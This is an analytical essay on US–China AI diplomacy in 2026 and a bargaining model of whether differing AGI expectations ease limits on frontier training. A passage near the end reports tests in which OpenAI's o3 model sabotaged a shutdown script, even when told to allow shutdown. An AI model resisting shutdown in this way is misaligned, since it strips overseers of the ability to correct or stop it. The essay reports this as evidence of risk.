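# Whether Differing US and Chinese Expectations of AGI Make Limits on Frontier AI Easier to Agree

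## What a frontier restraint agreement is and where US–China talks stand

A frontier restraint agreement is a deal between states that limits how far or how fast they develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the AI rules that governments discuss cover the use of existing systems, such as whether an army may let software launch an attack or what a company must check before selling a chatbot. A restraint agreement applies earlier, while developers are still building the system. The United States and China have no such agreement. Their presidents met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. The meetings produced a standing dialogue, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, an understanding that people should take part in military decisions.

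Much of the dispute over limits depends on what governments expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. An AGI could write software, design experiments and plan a military campaign about as well as professionals do now, and its owner could run many copies at once. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. One view is that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lead in science, cyberattack and weapons that its rival could never close. Another is that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and enrich many countries without giving any of them a decisive victory.

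The belief that matters for bargaining is the probability each government gives to AGI arriving soon and deciding the rivalry. A convinced state gives that outcome a high probability, and a skeptical state gives it a low one. The belief gap is the difference between the two probabilities. If one government puts the chance at 60 percent and the other at 10 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points. Leaders of a skeptical state may still consider AI useful and invest heavily in it for factories and hospitals, while thinking that no single breakthrough will decide the rivalry. The United States is usually described as the convinced state and China as the skeptical one, though how well this fits either government in late 2026 is debatable.

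### What the limits would cover

Developers train an AI model by feeding it text and other data. Computers gradually adjust the very large set of numbers that make up the model until its predictions improve. This takes compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity behind AI. Running the finished model for users also takes compute, but a limit on training need not restrict that. Frontier training means training models at least as capable as the strongest existing ones, and it is the most obvious thing for an agreement to limit.

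Negotiators could, for example, cap the compute used in a single training run or ban models above a certain level of ability. Inspectors could, in principle, check a compute cap by counting chips and hours, but researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same cap allows a stronger model each year. A ban based on ability would directly address what governments worry about, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

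The other target is automated AI research, in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and choose what to try next in order to produce stronger AI systems. If each generation of models speeds up the development of the next, progress could be faster than any schedule negotiators had in mind. An agreement might cover both training runs and automated research, because a laboratory limited only in its training runs could use its permitted compute for AI systems that look for better methods, and one limited only in automated research could still build a larger model by familiar means. However, research is harder to see from outside than a large data center.

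### Mutual and one-sided restraint

In a mutual restraint agreement, both parties accept the same kind of limits. In a one-sided agreement, only one party does, usually in return for a side payment, which is something of value outside the limits themselves, such as access to advanced chips or relief from tariffs. A mutual agreement can still be nearly one-sided in effect for a time. For example, a ban on training any model stronger than today's best would stop the leader immediately, while a follower could keep improving its models until it caught up.

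A state that expects less from AGI may give up less by accepting limits. It gives up roughly *p* × *V* + *E*, where *p* is its own estimate of the chance that unrestricted development would bring it a decisive AGI, *V* is the value of that victory, and *E* is the ordinary benefit of stronger models, such as better software and faster drug discovery. For a skeptical state *p* is small, so the total is closer to *E*. But *E* may still be large for a government that expects AI to bring great economic benefits.

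A low *p* has different consequences in the two kinds of deal. If only the skeptical state accepts limits, it gives up little by its own estimate, while the convinced state gains something it values highly. A side payment between the two valuations would satisfy both. If both states accept limits, the skeptical state's low *p* makes only its own limits easier to accept. The convinced state has to give up a prize it thinks is within reach, and it will do so only if it fears the rival's success, or AI that escapes human control, more than it wants to win. The skeptical state also has less reason to offer concessions for the other's restraint, because it doubts that the other was about to win anything decisive.

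If differing expectations of AGI do make limits seem like a small sacrifice to one government, the opportunity for agreement may last only as long as the difference does. A government that comes to share its rival's expectations will also see how much it is giving up.

### The road to the 2026 summits

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a department of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ahead of the 2026 talks, Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks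 did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance.

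The dialogue began in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during an eighth round of talks in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the leading figure on the American side. These were different officials from the diplomats and security staff who met in Geneva. Having trade negotiators handle AI may make it easier to bargain over it alongside tariffs and chips, though they are an unusual choice for anything resembling arms control.

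### Washington, September 2026

Trump lowered expectations before the Washington talks began. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that China took the same position. But at the White House, Xi publicly urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their positions may have been closer than they sound, since a leader can call for AI to stay under human control without offering to train smaller models.

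After the state visit of 23 to 25 September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed the results as the Chinese government saw them, with AI seventh of the eight. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to hold the next exchange in November 2026, and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

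The White House announced the same two measures in slightly different words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the Chinese ones. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and to SI incidents, and the next exchange is due "by" November. Trump had come to dislike the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House now uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, including today's chatbots. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI". So the dialogue's American name is not evidence that either government expects superintelligence in the technical sense of AI far beyond human ability.

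The incident channel was the more practical of the two results. Bessent had worked on it during the weekend before the summit, and some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It remained unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel could help a government find out whether a strange cyberattack was deliberate or the work of a system out of control, but it does not oblige anyone to stop building such systems.

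Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the leaders also agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Misuse concerns what people do with a finished system, and neither government announced any limit on frontier training or automated AI research. The Associated Press account in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability between the two countries last.

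### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 11 November, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), that Bessent had discussed the dialogue again in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from possible risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. The incident channel, which he described as still being worked on, would let either side promptly warn the other of something serious.

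Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

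Trump went a little further in an interview with NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but acknowledged that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so the quoted wording may not be exact. The article also reports that Trump said on the same day that he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow it. Together, the two remarks leave room for very light rules but hardly any for a cap on training.

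The most specific result emerged a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Reuters' report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes the principle as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." This is broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the public evidence for it is weaker. Biden and Xi affirmed the nuclear principle themselves, whereas the public source for the wider one is a cabinet member's television interview, and Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how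 the understanding would work.

Treasury Secretary Bessent defended the understanding by insisting that it had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead over China. His description fits everything the two governments agreed in 2026. A general can keep a human in the chain of command regardless of the size of the model advising on the decision, and a hotline is no more of a burden to a government that expects AGI next year than to one that never expects it. States could accept these measures without giving up anything they think important, whether or not they expect AGI. The summits therefore show that the two leaders will talk about AI and accept rules on its use that require little sacrifice. They offer almost no evidence on whether different expectations of AGI would make a more demanding limit easier or harder to accept.

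Proposals for the next step also stop short of restraint. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule could delay a product, and a strict one might discourage a laboratory from training a model it could not sell. But the laboratory could still train the model and use it in-house, including for AI research. When the piece appeared on 24 November, Caixin still described the dialogue's next session as set for that month.

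Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The main issues left for them to settle there are the final terms of the tariff cuts and what happens to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

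## The case that a gap in expectations makes a deal easier

The 2026 summits did not test whether a skeptical state would give up something substantial if offered enough in return. Research on negotiation gives a reason to think it might. In bargaining, a disagreement can be as useful as the common ground people are usually advised to look for. If a buyer believes a painting is a lost masterpiece and its owner believes it is a copy, they can settle on a price that both are glad to accept. Neither has to persuade the other, and the sale would fall through if an expert settled the question first.

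### Trading on a disagreement

Lax and Sebenius, in an article adapted from their 2006 book *3-D Negotiation*, describe a commercial version. An entrepreneur expects her company to keep growing fast, but a buyer who likes the company has doubts, and they cannot agree on a price. One solution is an earn-out, in which the buyer pays a fixed sum now and a further sum later if the company does well. Suppose the later sum is $10 million and depends on a sales target. If the owner puts the chance of reaching the target at 80 percent and the buyer puts it at 20 percent, she values the promise at $8 million, while he expects it to cost him about $2 million. The difference in expectations that blocked the sale can now help them agree on it. Lax and Sebenius trace the idea to work that Sebenius published in 1980 and 1984. They add that an earn-out needs adequate incentives and monitoring, because otherwise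 whoever runs the company after the sale could keep its results just under the target.

In a restraint agreement, a state would trade away its freedom to carry out frontier training and automated AI research. A government skeptical of AGI would place little value on that freedom, while a convinced rival would place a high value on ending it. The two could therefore make a deal without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, sharing values, or thinking well of each other's motives. A shared scientific view of AGI would remove the reason to trade, although many people treat it as the starting point for any treaty.

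Negotiators could also make the limits depend on the development they disagree about. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, which would restrict development only if and when models came close to being able to cause global threats. The proposal was meant to address uncertainty over whether AGI was two or three years away or a decade away. A government that thinks the threshold is remote would expect to give up almost nothing by signing, while one that thinks it is near would get limits when it wanted them. This is much like an earn-out, in which part of a company's sale price depends on its later performance. The difficulty is that the skeptical government would have to keep its promise just when events had shown its forecast to be wrong.

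### Who has argued for it

No one seems to have published the whole argument. Several writers have made parts of it, but most of them want the two sides to cooperate on shared risks, rather than one side accepting limits in return for concessions from the other.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke come closest to making this case, in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a major investment in a crash program to build it. Instead, they wrote, the government was promoting the use of AI throughout the economy. They also saw strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks and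 urged Washington to take up the opportunity.

Their reasoning does not involve a trade, however. They believe that American companies use fear of Chinese AGI to fend off regulation, and that this story of a race also hampers international cooperation. In The Wire China article, China's modest expectations matter because they should calm the Americans. That claim is independent of the trading argument, which is that China would give up little by holding back because it expects less from AGI.

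In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) judged that Beijing did not quite yet see AI as existential to Communist Party rule. If that changed, they thought, China could build enormous data centers much faster than the United States could. They therefore urged Washington to use the "policy window" before Beijing fully mobilized its industry for AI. They also thought President Trump's taste for deals made a bargain more likely than the usual talk of rivalry suggested.

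In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed that both countries compete freely on ordinary AI, including drug discovery and drone warfare, and agree that no one should build superintelligence. If negotiators could separate superintelligence from ordinary AI, a state skeptical of AGI would keep nearly everything it wanted. Hausenloy's case that Beijing would agree rests on Chinese academics' warnings about the danger to humanity, backed if necessary by an American threat of cyberattacks on data centers that broke the rules, rather than on Chinese indifference to superintelligence.

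Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis also sees the two countries pursuing different goals. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he compares their situation to a stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. In his account, the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI to work in industry and health care. He wants both countries to concentrate on the hares for now and pursue the stag together later. But Graylin also tries to persuade Washington that a decisive advantage from AGI may be illusory. If he succeeded, the American estimate of that advantage would fall toward the Chinese one, and the United States would lose its reason to offer China something in return for restraint.

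Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, argues in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How* that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way the heads of AI companies do. He thinks Beijing does not want the technology but fears it needs it to compete. He suggests a deal that would include a safety pledge on AI research that improves itself. If Dugan is right about both governments, their beliefs hardly differ, and a deal would have to draw on their shared unease instead.

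In a comment on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), a reader named OscarD applied the idea of trading on different beliefs to AI, though to another question. OscarD proposed that the US and China jointly build a superintelligence and let it work out what is morally right. Each government presumably expects such a system to favor its own ideals, so each should value the deal highly, and the gains from agreeing would be larger than if they held the same beliefs. The two governments would disagree here about where moral reasoning leads, and both would have to take superintelligence very seriously to sign.

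### A worked example

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes how one might analyze such deals by treating the main states as rational actors, putting numbers on their beliefs and assigning a value to each outcome. It notes that signatories may differ in how strongly they believe in AI's risks and benefits, but assumes for its own purposes that they have similar beliefs about the economic benefits. The example below uses the same general method but lets one belief differ.

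Each state *i* has its own probability, *p*ᵢ, that AGI will decide the rivalry. If it does not, both states get zero. If it does, there is a chance *q* = 0.1 of a catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control, which is worth −200 to each. Otherwise the winner gets +100 and the loser gets −100. Both governments agree that, if one state wins, it will be the United States with probability 0.7. They disagree only about *p*, which the United States puts at 0.6 and China at 0.1. The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative.

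Consider first what each expects without a deal. Leaving the catastrophe aside, the contest is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to the United States and −40 to China. Adding the catastrophe gives the value of a future in which AGI does decide the rivalry:

- United States: 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16
- China: 0.9 × (−40) − 0.1 × 200 = −56

Each government then multiplies its payoff by the probability it assigns to this future. The United States expects 0.6 × 16 = 9.6, and China expects 0.1 × (−56) = −5.6. American leaders think an unrestricted race is mildly favorable, even with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe if AGI proves decisive. Chinese leaders think it is unfavorable but are not very worried, because they doubt this future will happen.

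Now suppose that China alone accepts limits and the United States is then certain to win if anyone does:

- United States: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, which is 54 more than before
- China: 0.9 × (−100) − 0.1 × 200 = −110, which is 54 less than before

The change is equally large for both, but they weigh it differently. The United States values it at a gain of 54 × 0.6 = 32.4, and China at a loss of 54 × 0.1 = 5.4. Any side payment from the United States to China between 5.4 and 32.4 leaves both better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 15, for instance, the American position improves from 9.6 to 27 and China's from −5.6 to 4, so China, which expected to lose from the race, now expects to gain.

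The joint gain is 32.4 − 5.4 = 27, which is 54 times the belief gap of 0.5. The 54 is 0.3 × 0.9 × 200, where 0.3 is the chance of winning that China gives up, 0.9 is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, and 200 is the change in either side's result when a win passes from China to the United States. The side payment does not appear in the joint gain because it only moves value from one state to the other.

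The agreement does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because American laboratories carry on as before. By the American estimate, that risk is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent, with or without the deal. A US government that mainly feared losing control of AI would want a mutual freeze instead. A freeze would also take away the American prize, so it produces very different results in the same model.

### What the result depends on

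The most important assumption is that the prize is zero-sum and both governments care equally about the difference between winning and losing. A deal that only moves the chance of victory from one to the other then creates no value unless they disagree about how likely the contest is. But Chinese leaders might see an American victory as the end of party rule, while American leaders might see a Chinese victory as a grave but survivable defeat. In the example, the United States puts the probability of a contest at 0.6 and China puts it at 0.1, so the joint gain disappears if China cares six times as much as the United States about who wins (6 × 0.1 = 0.6).

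This may be why some analysts think a one-sided deal is hopeless. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept limits that put it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to push for a mutual agreement. The one-sided deal in the example puts China in that position, for a price of at least 5.4. If Salib is right, either China's *p* is higher than the skeptical picture suggests or its leaders care much more about losing than the example allows. Pride, which the model leaves out, could also explain the refusal.

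The example also leaves out the ordinary benefits of stronger models. If limits deprived China of growth worth 10.8 whether or not AGI ever arrived, its minimum price would rise to 16.2, the joint gain would fall to 16.2, and a bargain would be possible only while the belief gap exceeded 0.2. Hausenloy's narrow scope therefore matters a great deal to the argument, because a skeptical state will accept a low price only if the limits leave applied AI mostly alone.

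The result that the joint gain depends entirely on the belief gap also assumes that *q*, the chance of catastrophe, stays at 0.1 whoever is in the race. It could well fall, because American laboratories might take more time over safety with no rival close behind. If *q* fell to 0.05, the joint gain would rise from 27 to 36.5, and some gain would remain even if the two governments came to hold the same beliefs, because both would benefit from the lower risk. But *q* could also rise, for example if American developers became careless without competition or Chinese work continued in secret with fewer precautions. The joint gain would fall to 17.5 if *q* were 0.15, and would vanish at about 0.24.

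The deal must also hold. If American officials thought there was only an even chance that China would keep to the limits, they would offer concessions worth at most 16.2 points rather than 32.4. Below a one-in-six chance, they would not offer even the 5.4 points that an honest Chinese government needs. China also has reason to worry, since Washington can withdraw tariff relief or chip licenses much faster than a Chinese laboratory can recover lost years. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) concludes that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible for now. It recommends that the two countries work on safety separately, in parallel, which would need no such promises. In the example, though, a smaller belief gap and weaker enforcement both shrink the 27-point difference between the most Washington would offer and the least China would accept, so a large belief gap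 could make up for some mistrust.

The most awkward assumption is the 0.7 chance that the United States wins without a deal. The argument needs China to care little about AGI, but then China probably invests less in reaching it, and its restraint is worth less to the United States. If the United States already had a 90 percent chance of winning, Chinese limits would add only 18 to the value of an American victory instead of 54. Washington would then offer at most 10.8, Beijing would ask for at least 1.8, and the joint gain would fall to 9. If China were not in the race at all, the gain would be zero.

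The best reply comes from Brundage and Werner's point about mobilization. Washington would be getting China to give up its option to enter the race in earnest later, with its advantage in building power supplies. On that reading, 0.7 is a forecast over several years that includes the possibility that Beijing changes its mind. The deal would then be somewhat like insurance for Washington, and Beijing would ask for less in return while it thinks it is unlikely to use the option.

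Pressure on China has a similar double effect. Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, argues in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that the 2024 Geneva talks achieved nothing because Washington had no leverage, and that it now has some because it controls inputs China needs to reach the frontier. He wants the two countries to coordinate narrowly on runaway AI and weaponization and compete without restraint on everything else. His argument does not depend on a gap in expectations. In the model, however, chip controls that improve American odds make Chinese limits easier to obtain but also less valuable.

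### Why the view urges acting early

If China's estimate rises while the American one stays at 0.6, the range of acceptable payments narrows from below:

| China's probability | Least China would accept | Most the US would pay | Joint gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 32.4 | 27.0 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 32.4 | 21.6 |
| 0.4 | 21.6 | 32.4 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

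If both governments' expectations are 0.6, China asks for exactly what the United States would pay, so neither gains from the trade. If American expectations instead fall to 0.1, there is again no gain, but the price is 5.4 and neither government thinks the matter very important. A buyer who wants to use the gap therefore has reason to act while the seller still doubts that AGI will matter.

The gap in expectations may widen before it narrows. Suppose both governments see the same piece of news, and it is three times as likely in a world where AGI will decide the rivalry as in one where it will not. By Bayes' rule, a government at 60 percent should move to about 82 percent, and one at 10 percent should move to 25 percent. The gap widens from 50 points to 57, and the joint gain rises to almost 31. Stronger evidence would narrow the gap. If the news were ten times as likely in the decisive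 world, the two governments would move to about 94 and 53 percent, for a joint gain of 22. China's minimum price rises in both cases, from 5.4 to 13.5 after the weaker news and to about 28 after the stronger. Supporters of the view could fairly say that delay means Washington must offer more, even during a period when it does not make a deal less likely.

Seeking the deal could itself change Chinese expectations. Lax and Sebenius remark that a company owner's willingness to accept an earn-out may give the buyer more confidence in the business, and that helps the sale. But if Washington offered a lot for Chinese restraint, Chinese leaders would learn that people with access to the most advanced laboratories think AGI is close, and might raise the low estimate that made the offer attractive. If the offer raised their estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, China's minimum price would quadruple. Washington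 could disguise its eagerness by including the limits in a broader package of tariffs and chips, which is one argument for having trade officials run the talks. But it is hard to negotiate detailed controls on a technology while hiding a strong opinion about it.

Public talk of a race could have the same effect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. It also warns that China may feel compelled to join such a race if the story takes hold. American leaders may therefore push China to pursue superintelligence when they cite Chinese ambitions to justify their own program.

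Some arguments for an early deal don't depend on a gap in expectations. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the window for setting rules is closing because only about two dozen laboratories now work at the frontier in the two countries, and rules will be harder to set as commercial networks grow. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes a case for early deals in which the two governments agree about the odds. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both care mainly about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble. That leaves 9,800 units to divide between them. If one side's chance of winning reaches 99 percent, the amount left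 to divide falls to 879.

That opportunity lasts until it becomes clear who will win, so it could follow the one created by a belief gap, which ends once both governments agree that there is something to win. If China came to expect decisive AGI, it would no longer accept limits in return for small concessions, but it might become interested for the first time in sharing the result. However, the deal in the Forethought paper would divide power and would not necessarily limit frontier training.

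By late 2026 there were signs that the period when a deal would be easier was ending. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that experts who once insisted China was not seriously pursuing AGI have grown less certain, partly because of leaked remarks by the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion." Some readers took the piece as the journal's own opinion, and it did not call for a slowdown. In the model, such a warning bears at least as much on *q* as on *p*, since a government can fear a catastrophe without believing that any country would win the prize.

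Beijing has also shown no interest in limiting its AI for nothing in return. According to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, its position before the September summit was that the Americans were welcome to slow their own AI, but China had no intention of slowing down. That month its Foreign Ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). These refusals are weak evidence against a cheap deal, because even a government skeptical of AGI should refuse limits when it is offered nothing. In the example, China loses 5.4 by accepting them without payment. Neither government's published results from September mention an American payment for Chinese limits, so the refusals leave open how Beijing would respond to one.

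## The case that the state most convinced of AGI will not limit itself

A deal in which China alone holds back would leave American laboratories free to carry on. A deal in which both countries stop or slow down together would be harder to reach, and the US government may well be the obstacle. A government that is convinced AGI is coming and expects to win the race to build it would be giving up the most, and its skeptical rival has little reason to offer concessions in return.

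### What a mutual freeze is worth to each side

In the worked example, the United States expects 9.6 points from an unrestricted race and China expects −5.6. If both permanently stopped frontier training and automated AI research, and both kept their word, neither would win a decisive victory or suffer a catastrophe, so each would expect zero. The United States would then be 9.6 points worse off than in the race, and China would be 5.6 points better off. Even if China handed over its entire gain as a side payment, the United States would still be 4 points worse off than in the race.

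The belief gap makes a freeze harder to agree. Because China's estimate of the probability of AGI is low, it would need little compensation to accept limits alone, but it would also gain little from American restraint and so would offer little for it in a freeze. If China's estimate rose from 0.1 to a little over 0.17, with everything else unchanged, its gain from the freeze would reach 9.6, just enough to compensate the United States. At 0.6 its gain would be 33.6. So delay can help a US government that wants compensation for joining a freeze, even though it raises the compensation needed for a one-sided deal.

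These figures all assume that the chance of catastrophe, *q*, is 0.1. They change quickly as it rises:

| Chance of catastrophe (*q*) | What the US gains from a freeze | What China gains | Both together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | −9.6 | 5.6 | −4.0 |
| 0.15 | −2.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 12.0 |

At 0.15 the United States still prefers the race, but China could pay it enough to accept the freeze. Above 1/6 (about 0.167), the United States prefers the freeze even without payment.

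The American estimate of how likely AGI is to decide the rivalry, *p*, does not affect where that line falls. For the United States the race is worth *p* × (40 − 240*q*) and the freeze is worth zero, so changing *p* changes the size of the gain or loss from racing but never turns one into the other. A government at 90 percent and a government at 20 percent would both switch from race to freeze at a *q* of one in six, though the choice would matter more to the first.

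Conviction can even make a freeze easier to accept. Suppose the United States also loses 3 points in ordinary benefits from the freeze, such as better software, and *q* is 0.2. At a *p* of 0.6, the freeze is still worth 1.8 after subtracting that loss. At a *p* of 0.1, it is worth only 0.8 before subtracting the loss, and the government would turn it down because it sees too little danger to justify giving up those benefits.

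The American lead matters much more. If the United States had only an even chance of winning, it would want the freeze at any risk of catastrophe, because the race would be worth nothing to it even without a catastrophe. With a 60 percent chance of winning, it would want the freeze once *q* passed about 9 percent, and with a 90 percent chance, about 29 percent. Anything that lengthens the lead, including chip controls that work, therefore makes Washington less willing to stop. The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the example, it is twice as bad as losing to China. If American leaders thought it ten times as bad, they would want the freeze once *q* passed about 4 percent.

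### Why American officials refuse

In the model, a US government that rejects a freeze must think that it is ahead and that a Chinese victory is a larger danger than AI itself. US officials have said roughly this. Seth (2026) reported in June, in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, that Treasury Secretary Bessent had called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faces on AI. In September, President Trump responded to prominent industry figures' calls for a slowdown with a burst of posts about who would win. Leavy (2026) agreed with the president's instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

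Someone who expected AI to be only a very useful technology could say the same things about its military and commercial value. So the refusal does not show that the government is highly convinced of AGI, and even if it were, the model suggests that its conviction would not be the cause of the refusal.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest argument against limits of any kind. Dodge and Hochberg think China favors AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored the rules. Second, China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.

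They also object that arms control was designed for weapons such as missiles, which inspectors can count and check against a ceiling. The same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and a count of models would be the same either way. Dodge and Hochberg see the contest as one over computing time, engineers, electricity and the numbers that make up a trained model, and they think inspections and ceilings suit none of these. Their argument seems weakest for computing time, since large data centers are hard to hide.

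Their point about cheating is very strong if the cheating would succeed. In the case most favorable to a freeze, with *q* at 0.2, the United States gains 4.8 by joining. But if China secretly carried on and was certain to win if anyone did, the outcome would be worth −72 by the American estimate. A chance of more than one in fifteen that this happens makes racing the better choice. That threshold assumes that the United States notices nothing until it has lost, and it would be much higher if Washington could detect a breach and restart its own work in time.

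The evidence about Chinese intentions is thinner. Dodge and Hochberg compare China to Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and to the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control. The victors of the First World War imposed Versailles on Germany, which had strong reason to evade it. The Soviet Union had a mixed record. It violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it also destroyed an entire class of missiles while American inspectors watched.

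Dodge and Hochberg take the danger from AI itself seriously. They cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, the model still got around the script in 7 of 100. They conclude that controlling the spread of advanced AI is extremely important, but they would do it by denying adversaries the tools to make chips. They also write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, which works against an enemy's system but is much less reassuring if a state loses control of its own.

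### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In an earlier arms negotiation, the United States was also the side more convinced that a new technology would work. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research program, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop defenses, some based in space, that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Many American physicists thought it could not work, but Reagan believed in it and hoped it would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

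Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. In two days they went from discussing halving their arsenals to discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined its SDI research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan offered to stay in the 1972 missile defense treaty for ten years and to share the finished defenses with Moscow. Gorbachev did not believe the offer to share, Reagan would not accept the word "laboratory", and the meeting ended without an agreement.

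In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defense program, as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet scientists had been arguing that an attacker could overcome such defenses far more cheaply than the Americans could build them, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, publicly urged the change. In December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which put no limits on SDI. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by mid-1991.

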